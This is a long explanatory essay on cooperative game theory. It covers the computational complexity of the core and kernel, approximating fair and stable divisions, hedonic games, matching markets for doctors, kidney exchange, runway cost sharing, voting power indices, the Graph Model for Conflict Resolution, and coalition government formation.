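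Payne and Riley tested the method with up to 25 agents. An older method was up to 5.8 times faster, but it assigns agents some coalitions they don't belong to, whose values they have no reason to calculate correctly. Under the newer method, an agent could still understate the worth of one of its own coalitions to steer the others towards a different structure, a problem Payne and Riley leave open. Sharing the work also doesn't slow its growth. With 25 agents, each does only a twenty-fifth of the work, but five more agents would multiply the number of coalitions by 32.

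### Testing whether a division is stable

If a computer has a list of all 33.6 million coalition values for 25 players, it can test whether a division is in the core by going through the list once. With more players, the list soon becomes too long to write down. Researchers therefore study games with a *compact description*, such as a formula, and ask how quickly the amount of computation grows as the description gets longer.

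Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou did this in 1994 for *graph games*. Each pair of players has a number, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers for all the pairs inside it. A negative number could represent two firms that get in each other's way. With 25 players, this takes 300 numbers instead of the list of 33.6 million.

The Shapley value is easy to compute in these games, because each player gets half of every number that involves them. Checking whether this division is stable is much harder. A coalition receives everything its members earn among themselves, plus half of the numbers that link them to outsiders. It can block the division exactly when those linking numbers add up to less than zero. In that case the core is empty, because the coalition and the outsiders would earn more as two separate groups than together. There are 16,777,215 ways to divide 25 players into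 two groups, and nobody knows a method that quickly checks for a negative total in every graph game.

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the work grows:

- *P* contains the questions that some method always answers in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length.
- *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.
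- *co-NP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.

A question is *complete* for a class if it is at least as hard as every other question in that class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the complete questions in NP and co-NP, but nobody has proved this.

Deng and Papadimitriou determined the computational difficulty of the core in graph games and made conjectures about the bargaining set and the kernel. The *kernel* compares players two at a time. For players i and j, we find the largest excess of any coalition that includes i but not j, and the largest excess of any that includes j but not i. In a kernel division the two are equal, unless the player with the smaller excess already gets only what they could get alone. In the earlier game with firms A, B and C, the division 3, 7, 11 is in the kernel because each two-firm coalition has an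 excess of 2.

Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008) proved both conjectures in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*. They also showed that the results below hold for compact games in general, as long as a computer can quickly calculate any one coalition's worth.

| Question | Complete for | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Is this division in the core? | co-NP | One blocking coalition proves a "no", but nobody knows a short proof of "yes" that works for every game |
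| Does the game have a core? | co-NP | A timetable of at most n coalitions that earns more than the grand coalition proves a "no" |
| Is this division in the kernel? | Δ₂ᵖ | We could answer quickly if we could get instant answers to a series of NP questions |
| Is this division in the bargaining set? | Π₂ᵖ | Even a "no" is hard to prove, because after naming an objection we must show that no counter-objection exists |

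Like the bargaining set, the kernel is non-empty in every game that has an imputation. Agents can therefore be certain that some division lies in the kernel and still be unable to tell whether a particular proposal does.

These worst-case results suggest that every method will be slow for some games, but many games are easier. A parliament with ten parties has only 1,023 coalitions to check. In a convex game with 25 players, paying each player the value they add as they join gives a division in the core and requires only 25 coalition values. Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham showed that in graph games whose links nearly form a tree, we can quickly test whether a division is in the core. Greco and colleagues proved a similar result for the kernel, although the running time also depends on how large the numbers are.

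Some public-good problems are easy too. *Testing Core Membership in Public Goods Economies* (Bodwin, 2017) assumes that every contribution benefits everyone else, that extra contributions bring diminishing returns, and that outsiders contribute nothing if a coalition breaks away. To find a blocking coalition, its method starts with all the players. In each round, it either finds that the current group can block or removes the player least likely to belong to any blocking coalition. With 25 players, this takes at most 25 rounds, if a computer can solve the optimisation problem in each round.

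### Estimating fair and stable divisions

In most games the Shapley value depends on the worth of every coalition. But it is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw a random order in which the players join, record how much each one adds to the coalition's worth, repeat this many times and average each player's results.

A standard inequality by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives an error guarantee. If a player's contributions all lie within a range of width R, then after m random orders the probability of an error of ε or more is at most

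2 exp(−2mε²/R²).

About 34,500 random orders are enough to give a probability of at least 95% that all 25 estimates are off by at most 1% of R. For 100 players, about 41,500 orders are enough, although the players can form more than 10³⁰ coalitions. *K-Core Minimization* (2019) uses this kind of joint guarantee for a network whose links are the players.

An error of 1% of the total can still be too large. When 101 people divide 1 unit by majority vote, each person's Shapley value is about 0.0099, so an error of 0.01 is about as large as the value itself. Reducing the error to a tenth requires sampling 100 times as many player orders.

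Researchers looking for a stable division usually try to compute the least core, which minimises the most that any coalition can gain by leaving. This is a linear programming problem with one inequality for every coalition. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that solves the problem for only a random sample of coalitions. With high probability, the result satisfies all but a small fraction of the full set of inequalities. According to *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017), if a game has a core, the sample needed for this type of guarantee grows only as a fixed power of the number of players.

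However, a small fraction of the inequalities can be a large number. If 1% of them fail in a game with 25 players, more than 335,000 coalitions may be able to block, and the players need to find only one.

Gemp and colleagues avoid linear programming. In their simplest method, we choose ε, start from equal shares and check one coalition at a time. If its members get too little, we give each of them the same raise, then take an equal amount from everyone to restore the total. In the game with firms A, B and C, the smallest possible ε is 2. With that ε, B and C need 18 but start with 14, so they get 2 more each. All three firms then give up 4/3, which leaves A with about 5.7 and the others with about 7.7 each. Further steps lead towards 3, 7 and 11, the only division in this game's least core.

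This method converges whenever the ε-core is non-empty. For a version that checks random batches of coalitions, Gemp and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall decreases in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of steps. Under this guarantee, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many steps.

*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) estimates the whole core by finding some of its corners. In each round, the method gives the players random weights and finds the core division with the highest weighted total. The estimate consists of the corners found and everything between them. In a game with eight players, 1,000 rounds found on average 543 of the core's 1,405 corners, enough to cover 97% of its volume.

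Every division in this estimate is stable, whereas a division based on a sample of coalitions may not be. But the estimate can miss stable divisions, and there is no general guarantee of how much it covers after a given number of rounds. Each round also uses the inequalities for all the coalitions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. The largest game tested had 13 players.

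### Hedonic games

Choosing housemates or research partners can be a hedonic game, in which players care only about who else is in their coalition. Researchers have also used such games to test AI agents built on language models. Two standards of stability are common:

- A coalition structure is *core-stable* if there is no group whose members would all prefer to form their own coalition.
- It is *Nash-stable* if no single player would prefer to be alone or to join another existing coalition. The members of that coalition have no say.

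*Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives a version of the three-roommates example in which no structure meets either standard. As before, person 1 prefers person 2, person 2 prefers person 3, and person 3 prefers person 1. All three can now also share together, but each would rather be alone than do so.

| Coalition structure | Group that would break away | Single player who would move |
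|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 share | 2 and 3 | 2 joins 3 |
| 2 and 3 share | 1 and 3 | 3 joins 1 |
| 1 and 3 share | 1 and 2 | 1 joins 2 |
| All three share | Any person alone | Anyone leaves |
| Everyone is alone | Any pair | Anyone joins another person |

A structure can also be core-stable without being Nash-stable, or the reverse. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) gives an example with five players who all like pairs best and being alone least. Two pairs and a single player are core-stable, because the four players in pairs are already in groups of their favorite size. But this structure isn't Nash-stable, because the single player would rather join one of the pairs. A pair and a trio are Nash-stable, because nobody gains by moving alone, but they aren't core-stable, because two members of the trio would rather leave together and form a pair.

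Under some conditions on preferences, a core-stable structure always exists, such as when all players rank coalitions by the same score. We can then build one by forming the coalition with the highest score and repeating this with the remaining players. No group can block the result, for the same reason as in the earlier construction that used worth per member.

Woeginger describes two more conditions for games in which each player regards every other player as either a friend or an enemy:

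- *Friends come first.* Players want as many friends as possible in their coalition and use the number of enemies only to break ties. We get a core-stable structure by putting two players together whenever a chain of friendships leads from each of them to the other. A computer can do this quickly.
- *Enemies come first.* Players want as few enemies as possible and use the number of friends only to break ties. A core-stable structure always exists here too, but it must include a largest possible group of mutual friends. Finding such a group is at least as hard as any question in NP.

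Neither condition guarantees Nash stability. If one player likes another who doesn't like them back, the first will keep joining the second, who will keep leaving. *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (Chen, Csáji and colleagues, 2022) reports that deciding whether a Nash-stable structure exists is NP-complete even when players prioritize friends over enemies.

Core stability is harder still in *additive* hedonic games, where players give each other positive or negative numbers and judge a coalition by the sum. With 25 players, testing one structure for Nash stability means checking at most 600 possible moves. Testing it for core stability may require searching millions of coalitions, and there are far more structures to test. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a core-stable structure exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. This class contains questions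 such as "Is there a structure that no coalition blocks?", where even a correct "yes" may be hard to check. According to *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015), the problem remains complete for Σ₂ᵖ even if any two players give each other the same number and each player gives most of the others zero.

### Agreements that nobody can check

A player, whether a person or a program, can prove that a division is outside the core by naming a coalition and showing what its members would gain by rejecting the division. There may be no short proof that a division is in the core, so when a player claims that it is, the others must either trust the claim or search for a blocking coalition themselves. Trusting the claim is risky if the player making it benefits from the division.

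Bodwin argues that the core is not a convincing standard if it assumes that players can quickly find deviations that take exponential time to compute. This is a fair objection, since an agreement outside the core may last for years if nobody finds the coalition that could overturn it. But such an agreement could collapse as soon as one player gets a better search program. To predict whether it will last, we would need to know both what each coalition can earn and how well each player can search.

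## Where the theory works in economics

In some economic problems, only a few kinds of group can upset an agreement, so nobody has to check millions of coalitions. A house sale, for example, needs only one buyer and one seller. A larger group of traders can do no better than split into such pairs and pool the gains.

### Buyers, sellers and prices

Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I*, study markets of this kind. Each seller owns one house, each buyer wants one, and anyone can pay anyone else. In their example, three buyers value three houses as follows, in thousands of dollars (the names are added here):

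| House | Value to its owner | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Value to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 17 |

If Ann buys house 1, she and its owner gain 23 − 18 = 5 between them, whatever the price. The total gain is highest when Ben buys house 1, Cara buys house 2 and Ann buys house 3, which gives 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. Selling house 2 to Ben would give a gain of 9, more than any other single sale, but the other two sales could then add at most 5.

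At prices of 22, 20.5 and 19 for houses 1, 2 and 3, the buyers choose the best arrangement. Ben would gain 4 from house 1, 3.5 from house 2 and 3 from house 3, so he chooses house 1. Ann gains most from house 3, and Cara gains only from house 2. The result is also in the core. For example, Ben and the owner of house 2 gain 4 and 5.5, a total of 9.5, which is more than the 9 they could make by trading with each other.

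Shapley and Shubik prove that every assignment game has a core, and that the core consists of exactly the outcomes that prices can produce by balancing supply and demand. The timetable test for an empty core helps explain why the core is never empty in these games. The majority game fails the test because we can't turn a circle of three half-time partnerships into full-time pairs without leaving somebody out. In a market, every partnership joins a buyer to a seller, so a circle must have an even number of members. It splits into two sets of full-time pairs, and one of these sets earns at least as much as the half-time partnerships.

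The prediction is less reliable if traders collude. Shapley and Shubik also analyse a market for identical horses, with eight sellers and ten buyers, in which five horses change hands at a price between $21 and $21.50. The fifth-keenest buyer gains at most $1 from trading. If that buyer stayed away, the price would fall to between $20 and $21, so the four keener buyers might pay the fifth not to take part. The core doesn't capture this tactic because it is based only on what a coalition can earn by trading among its own members.

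With few traders, the core can include a wide range of terms of trade. Edgeworth conjectured that competition would determine the terms as the number of traders grew, and Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved this in 1963 for a broad class of economies. As Serrano states their theorem, competitive outcomes are always in the core, and any other core outcome can be blocked once the economy contains enough copies of each trader.

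Suppose growers have 10 apples each, bakers have 10 loaves each, and x apples with y loaves are worth √(xy) to anyone. If one apple trades for one loaf, everyone ends up with 5 of each. With a single grower and a single baker, the core also contains a deal that gives the grower 4 of each good and the baker 6. Neither can do better alone, because either good is worth nothing without the other.

With two growers and two bakers, this deal fails because both growers can leave with one baker, taking 20 apples and 10 loaves. If the baker gets 8.5 apples and 4.25 loaves, worth 6.01, each grower gets 5.75 apples and 2.875 loaves, worth 4.07, so all three gain.

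| Number of growers and of bakers | Amount of each good a grower can get in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 4.14 to 5.86 |
| 10 | 4.87 to 5.13 |
| 100 | 4.99 to 5.01 |

The theorem explains competitive prices without assuming that somebody announces them. It requires that a group that leaves can use its own goods without interference from outsiders, and that every trader has many close competitors. A single grower facing 100 bakers has no close competitors, so the grower would keep a strong position.

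In these markets, the theory predicts behaviour. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) cites a 1976 laboratory experiment that supports the core as a prediction of the outcome when people bargain without a formal procedure.

### Matching students with hospitals

Prices can't always determine who is matched with whom. Hospitals in the United States, for example, set the salaries of new doctors before they know whom they will hire. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley asked how to match two groups of people or organisations in such cases. They called a matching *stable* if nobody would rather be unmatched and no two parties from different groups both prefer each other to their current match. As in the housing market, we need to check only pairs, so the stable matchings form the core.

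Suppose that three hospitals have one job each, and three students want one.

| Student | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | City, Hill, Lake | City | Noah, Leo, Mia |
| Mia | City, Lake, Hill | Lake | Mia, Noah, Leo |
| Noah | Lake, Hill, City | Hill | Leo, Noah, Mia |

In Gale and Shapley's procedure, *deferred acceptance*, students apply to their favourite hospital first. Each hospital provisionally keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice.

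1. Leo and Mia apply to City, and Noah applies to Lake. City keeps Leo and rejects Mia.
2. Mia applies to Lake, which prefers her to Noah and rejects him.
3. Noah applies to Hill, which keeps him. Every student now has a place, so the hospitals confirm their choices.

Mia would rather be at City, but City has already rejected her for Leo. Because a hospital replaces an applicant only with one it ranks higher, City can't want her back later. The same argument applies to any student who prefers another hospital, so the matching is stable. The procedure must end because no student applies to the same hospital twice.

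If the hospitals make the offers instead, City chooses Noah, Lake chooses Mia and Hill chooses Leo. Each student has one offer, so the procedure ends after one round. This matching is also stable, but Leo and Noah are worse off than before. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the side making the proposals always gets its best stable matching, and the other side gets its worst.

When students propose, they can't gain by lying about their preferences, but a hospital sometimes can. If City claimed that it would accept only Noah, it would reject both Leo and Mia. Mia would still displace Noah at Lake, but now Leo would apply to Hill and keep Noah from getting a place there. Noah would then apply to City, which would get its first choice. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no method that always gives a stable matching can make honesty the best strategy for every participant. But in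 simulations that he and Elliott Peranson published in 1999, very few participants in large markets could gain by lying.

Roommates have no such guarantee, because they form a single group in which everyone both makes and receives applications. In the earlier example with three roommates, person 1 would apply to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Everyone would keep the only application they received, and the procedure would stop even though no two people had chosen each other.

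Even a two-sided market may have no stable matching if some students apply as couples. Suppose Dana and Eli will work only if Dana gets the job at City and Eli the one at Lake. Finn wants either job but prefers City. City prefers Dana to Finn, and Lake prefers Finn to Eli.

- If the couple has both jobs, Finn and Lake would both gain by replacing Eli with Finn.
- If Finn works at Lake, City has a vacancy and he moves there.
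- If Finn works at City, the couple can displace him and take both jobs.

### What happened in the markets for doctors

Roth applied this theory to real labour markets. In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes years before graduation. Students had to commit before they knew what kind of medicine they wanted to practise. Hospitals also set short deadlines, so students often had to answer one offer without knowing whether a better one would follow.

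In the early 1950s, the medical profession set up a central clearinghouse. Roth showed in 1984 that its method was essentially deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. Participation was voluntary, yet the clearinghouse filled almost all residencies for several decades. Roth attributed this success to the stability of its matchings. If the matchings had been unstable, some doctors and hospitals could have done better by making private deals.

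The American experience alone can't establish this, because any central deadline might have stopped the early offers. Britain provided a better comparison, since different regions adopted different methods. In a 1991 study, Roth found that stable schemes in Edinburgh and Cardiff had lasted, while Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield had abandoned unstable ones. However, two small markets, Cambridge and the London Hospital, still used unstable schemes. So stability seems to help a scheme survive, but it isn't always necessary.

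Economists first used the theory to explain these institutions and then to help improve them. Roth began designing such markets in the 1990s, and he and other economists have used versions of deferred acceptance elsewhere, including in school admissions.

### Kidneys and houses

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. Two such patients can swap donors. If countries pool their patients, we can treat each country as a player whose payoff is the number of its own patients who receive a kidney. Countries can't transfer this payoff to one another.

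Countries may have little reason to share the patients who are easiest to match. Suppose that country A has two patients who could swap donors with each other, and each could also swap with a different patient in country B. Two patients receive a kidney if A arranges its own swap, and four do if it pools its patients with B's. But A gets two transplants either way, so it gains nothing by cooperating. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus, 2025) reports that European programmes often share only the patients they could not match at home.

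Kidney exchange resembles the roommate problem, because any two compatible patient–donor pairs can swap. The core is never empty with two countries, but Csáji and colleagues construct a case with three countries in which it is empty. Such cases may be rare in practice, since Collette always found a core solution in simulations with realistic data. When the core isn't empty, it contains a solution with the highest possible number of transplants. If the number of countries is fixed, a computer can find a core solution in a reasonable time, even when each country has many patients.

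The core doesn't stop countries from hiding patients, because it takes the list of patients as given. Itai Ashlagi and Roth proved that if a rule always rewards honesty and never leaves a participant with fewer transplants than it could arrange alone, the rule can't guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants.

Houses are easier to allocate than roommates, even without money. Suppose everyone owns one house and points to the house they like best. Whenever the pointing forms a circle, each person in it takes the house they pointed to and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining houses. This method, *top trading cycles*, always produces an allocation in the core. Circles of three aren't a problem here because three people can all swap houses at once, whereas three roommates can't all pair up.

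Ownership is often more complicated, as some people may own several houses or none, and some houses may belong to everyone. In 2019 Ivan Balbuzanov and Maciej Kotowski proposed the *exclusion core* for such cases. A group can block an allocation if all its members gain and the only outsiders who lose are people it can evict. Evictions can form a chain, so if Rosa owns the house where Sam lives, and Sam owns the house where Tim lives, Rosa can threaten to evict Sam unless he evicts Tim.

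In *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core* (October 2026), Klaus, Chen and Triêu study problems in which each object belongs either to one person or to everyone. They prove that the exclusion core is then a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set, if we count only these eviction-based moves. Some sequence of blocking moves also leads to the core from any allocation outside it. Many coalition games lack these two properties.

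The result on stable sets can fail if some objects belong to a few people jointly. It is not known whether blocking moves can always reach the exclusion core in such cases. The theorems describe what groups could do with their ownership rights, and showing that tenants behave this way would take other evidence.

### Sharing the cost of a runway

Suppose three planes of different sizes use one runway. A runway long enough for the small plane would cost 6 million, one for the medium plane 12 million, and one for the large plane 20 million. The longest runway serves all three, so the planes' owners need to split the 20 million.

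A shortcut to computing the Shapley value in this game is to divide the runway into sections and split the cost of each section equally among the planes that need it.

| Section | Cost | Small plane pays | Medium plane pays | Large plane pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The shortcut follows from Shapley's axioms. For each section of runway, the planes that need it are interchangeable and the others are dummy players. Additivity lets us add up each plane's shares of the sections' costs. A thousand planes could form about 10³⁰¹ coalitions, but we only need to sort the planes by the length of runway they require.

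The division is also stable. The small and medium planes pay 7 million together, while a separate runway for the two of them would cost 12 million. In general, the savings from sharing a runway form a convex game, so the Shapley value is always in the core.

The same game has other reasonable answers. The nucleolus, for example, charges the planes 3, 4.5 and 12.5 million, and this division is also in the core. To choose between the nucleolus and the Shapley value, an airport has to decide which principle of fairness it prefers. The Shapley value has a practical advantage, because the airport can explain it to an airline in one sentence: each plane pays an equal share of the cost of every section it needs.

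In 1977 Stephen Littlechild and G. F. Thompson applied this approach to landing fees at Birmingham Airport in England. They compared the fees the airport charged with those calculated from the theory. They used the theory to judge whether the existing fees were fair, not to predict what the airport would charge.

### Votes and voting power

Shapley and Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting in 1954. Their index measures a party's power as the share of all possible joining orders in which its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

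Suppose that party A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a law needs 51.

| Order of joining | Decisive party |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A has an index of 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each, so B has no more power than C despite having 49 times as many votes. The Shapley values in the earlier glove market are the same, because the owner of the only right glove, like A, needs one partner and can choose either.

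Small parties can have much more power than their size suggests. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which two large parties have 48 seats each and four small ones have 1 each. Each small party has 10% of the power, so together the four have 40% of the power with 4% of the seats. If the parties instead have 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1 seats, the party with 5 is as powerful as each large party, and the three smallest have no power.

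The index exists even in voting games without a core because its calculation doesn't depend on whether any coalition would hold together. It doesn't depend on what the parties want either. Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party have 40 seats each and a centre party has 20. Any two can pass a law, so the index gives each party 1/3. But if the parties are choosing a tax rate, and each prefers rates closer to its own ideal, the centre party's ideal rate beats every other rate in a vote. The index still gives each party 1/3, because it counts an alliance of left and right against the centre as no less likely than any other.

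This objection rules out using the index to predict tax policy. It matters less to people writing a constitution, since the voting rules will probably outlast the current parties and their opinions. They can use the index to check whether a proposed system gives some members far more or less power than intended. The theory serves here as a standard of fairness, as it does in the airport game, and not as a way to predict who will govern.

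### Maskin's judgement and the 2012 prize

Clearinghouses that use stability against groups, a concept from cooperative game theory, have placed thousands of doctors in jobs. Roth and Shapley received the 2012 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for work on stable allocations and market design. The prize is strong evidence against the broadest form of Maskin's 2016 claim that cooperative game theory "has had relatively little effect on economics".

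According to the Nobel committee's *Popular information*, economists recognised the real-world relevance of Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper only after Roth began to study the market for doctors in the early 1980s. Cooperative theory was also not enough by itself, because market designers need non-cooperative theory to work out whether participants will report their preferences honestly.

Maskin's judgement is more convincing as a claim about which coalitions will form. In the housing and hospital markets, the only groups that matter are pairs of a known kind. In the airport game, everyone shares one runway from the start, and the voting index doesn't predict any coalition. None of these methods could predict whether the three firms discussed earlier will form a cartel, because any number of them may join and there are externalities.

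## Conflict analysis, governments and treaties

In the markets and cost-sharing problems above, money measures what each coalition is worth. The parties to a dispute over pollution, arms or a treaty may know which outcomes they prefer but be unable to say by how much. *Conflict analysis* requires only that each party can rank the outcomes. An analyst lists the possible states of the dispute, the moves between states that each party controls, and how each party ranks the states.

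### From metagames to the Graph Model

Nigel Howard began this line of work with *metagame analysis*, which he set out in a 1971 book. *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Hipel, Fang and Kilgour, 2019) illustrates it with a simplified negotiation in which the United States and China each decide whether to make deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

| State | United States' ranking | China's ranking |
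|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only the United States cuts | 4th | 1st |
| Only China cuts | 1st | 4th |
| Neither cuts | 3rd | 3rd |

Each country does better by not cutting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is that neither cuts, even though both would prefer that both cut. Howard saw this as a breakdown of the usual definition of rationality. He studied *metagames*, the games that would result if one side could choose after learning the other's choice. He used them to define stability for parties that expect others to respond to their moves.

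A party has an *improvement* if it can move on its own to a state it prefers. For a given party, a state is:

- *Nash stable* if the party has no improvement.
- *General metarational* if, after each improvement, the others could respond in a way that leaves the party no better off than at the start, even if this also hurts them.
- *Symmetric metarational* if, in addition, the party could not escape this punishment by moving again.
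- *Sequentially stable* if the others could punish each improvement using only moves that benefit themselves.

Suppose both countries are cutting emissions and the United States stops. China can then stop too, which leaves the United States with its third choice instead of its second. China would want to, because it would move from its worst outcome to its third choice. The same reasoning applies if China stops first, so mutual cuts are stable under all definitions except Nash's.

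The definitions give different results for two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. If both plan to swerve, either could gain by going straight. The other could punish this by going straight as well, but that would cause a crash, which both rank last. Both swerving is therefore general metarational, but it isn't sequentially stable because the threat isn't credible.

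Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel extended Howard's method from 1979 on, adding sequential stability. In 1987 Marc Kilgour, Hipel and Liping Fang published the *Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, which uses an arrow for every move a party can make from one state to another, so a model can include irreversible moves. The Graph Model also has two definitions of stability for parties that look further ahead, one for a fixed number of moves and one for unlimited foresight. A state is an *equilibrium* if it is stable for every party.

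An earlier article with the same main title, *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kilgour and Hipel, 2005), gives two reasons for preferring the graph model to an ordinary non-cooperative game. In many negotiations, nobody knows in advance who will act first. Utilities are also hard to measure, and they allow random strategies, which are poor advice for a president choosing between war and peace.

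### The Elmira groundwater dispute

In 1991 a carcinogen turned up in the groundwater that supplied the town of Elmira, Ontario. The province's Ministry of the Environment ordered the company Uniroyal Chemical to clean it up. Uniroyal could delay by appealing, accept the order or abandon its plant. The Ministry could modify the order to make it more acceptable, and the local governments could support the original order or take no position. Kilgour and Hipel's model has nine states, of which these six matter most:

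| State | Order | Uniroyal | Local governments | Ministry's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Delays | Take no position | 6th |
| 5 | Original | Delays | Support the original order | 5th |
| 6 | Modified | Delays | Support the original order | 8th |
| 7 | Original | Accepts | Support the original order | 1st |
| 8 | Modified | Accepts | Support the original order | 4th |
| 9 | Either | Abandons the plant | Either | 9th |

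The last column follows from the Ministry's priorities. Above all, the Ministry wanted Uniroyal to keep its plant open. Next, it wanted the company to accept an order and not delay, and then to leave the order unmodified itself. Finally, it wanted local support if it kept the original order, but not if it modified the order.

The dispute began in state 1. The local governments preferred state 5 and could reach it on their own by supporting the order. No single party then had a reason to move. The Ministry could only modify the order, which would lead to state 6. Uniroyal could accept the order or leave, but it preferred to delay. State 5 is stable for every party under all the definitions, but so are states 8 and 9, and the analysis gives no way to choose among the three.

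State 5 lasted for several months, until the Ministry and Uniroyal announced an agreement that amounted to state 8. Both preferred it to state 5, but reaching it took one move by each. If Uniroyal had accepted the original order first, the Ministry would have had its favourite outcome and no reason to modify the order. If the Ministry had modified the order first, it would have had to rely on Uniroyal to accept it. The local governments had no part in the agreement and ended up worse off.

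Xu (2018), in *Coalitional Stabilities*, describes such a change as an "equilibrium jump". A *coalition improvement* is a state that a coalition's members can reach through their own moves and that all of them prefer to the present one, even if some steps on the way make the mover worse off. Each individual definition then has a version for coalitions:

- *Coalition Nash stability*: the coalition has no improvement.
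- *Coalition general metarationality*: after each improvement, outsiders could respond so that at least one member is no better off than at the start.
- *Coalition symmetric metarationality*: in addition, the coalition could not then move to a state that all its members prefer to the original one.
- *Coalition sequential stability*: outsiders could punish each improvement using only moves that benefit themselves.

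State 5 fails all four tests for the coalition of the Ministry and Uniroyal. The local governments could respond to the agreement only by withdrawing their support, which would still leave both partners better off than in state 5. State 8 passes all four tests for every coalition. Nobody can undo the modification or the acceptance, so the only moves left are for the local governments to withdraw their support or for Uniroyal to close its plant. Every group that could make these changes has at least one member who would not want them.

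A state that is Nash stable for every coalition resembles a division in the core, and it can fail to exist for the same reason. For the three roommates, each pairing is an equilibrium, because nobody wants to leave a shared room to live alone. But two people can always switch to a pairing they both prefer, so all three pairings would be unstable under coalition analysis, and it would predict none of them.

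### Prediction or reconstruction?

The Elmira case is weak evidence that the method can predict coalitions. Kilgour and Hipel write that the dispute was an important motivation for coalition analysis, so they already knew the outcome when they developed the method. *Coalition analysis in the graph model for conflict resolution* (Inohara and Hipel, 2008) extended the other three definitions to coalitions and applied them to a dispute over a chemical plant's pollution of an aquifer, again after the event.

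An analyst who knows how a dispute ended may choose rankings that predict that outcome, perhaps without noticing. There are also several definitions of stability, and at least one is likely to fit it. To test the method properly, the analyst would have to record the rankings and choose a definition before the parties settle.

The method is more convincing as a way to warn of risks. An adviser to Elmira's local governments could have used it to see that state 5 was vulnerable to a deal between the other two parties. Analysts can also change one ranking and check whether the result changes. The software takes only seconds for most real disputes, but it took about eight hours to analyze sequential stability alone in a model of trade negotiations with six parties and over 100,000 states.

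### Which parties govern together

Parliaments provide better evidence because hundreds of governments have formed and their seat counts are public. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that parties dividing a fixed prize should form minimal winning coalitions, which would lose their majority if any member left, because an unnecessary member would take a share without helping the coalition win.

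The sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1961 that coalition partners expect shares in proportion to the resources they bring. Under *Gamson's law*, which applies this idea to governments, a party's share of the ministries matches its share of the governing coalition's seats. Suppose parties A, B and C have 45, 40 and 15 of 100 seats. Any two of them form a minimal winning coalition.

| Government | A's share of ministries | B's share of ministries | C's share of ministries |
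|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 53% | 47% | 0 |
| A and C | 75% | 0 | 25% |
| B and C | 0 | 73% | 27% |

B and C each do best with the other. If parties care only about ministries, Gamson's law therefore predicts that B and C will govern together and the largest party will go into opposition.

In *Multiparty Government* (1990), Michael Laver and Norman Schofield counted about 200 governments formed when no party had a majority, in twelve European countries between 1945 and 1987. About 40% were minimal winning coalitions. Slightly fewer were minority governments, and nearly a quarter were oversized, meaning they included at least one party whose votes they didn't need. Most of these governments therefore did not fit Riker's prediction.

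One reason is that parties also care about policy. In the earlier example of a parliament with 40 seats on the left, 20 in the centre and 40 on the right, the centre party may be able to govern alone because the left and right can't agree on a replacement. Oversized coalitions can make sense if leaders aren't sure all their members will vote with them, as Riker recognised, or if they want to pass a law that requires more than a simple majority.

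Gamson's law is much more accurate. In 1973, Eric Browne and Mark Franklin compared parties' shares of seats with their shares of ministries in thirteen European democracies and found a correlation above 0.9. Small parties received slightly more ministries than their proportional share.

This result is a puzzle for bargaining theory. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a patient proposer among three equally powerful parties keeps two thirds, however many seats it has. The model therefore predicts that C would get 67% of the ministries if it led the talks, while Gamson's law predicts 27% at most. In 2006 Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted ministries by importance and still found roughly proportional shares, with no bonus for the party that led the talks.

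However, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found such a bonus in 2005, when they measured parties by voting weight instead of seats. The example shows how both results are possible. A, B and C have equal voting weights, because any two can form a majority. If A leads the talks and governs with C, its 75% of the ministries is proportional to its seats, but well above the half that its voting weight would suggest. Large parties usually lead the talks, so it is hard to separate the advantage of proposing from the advantage of size.

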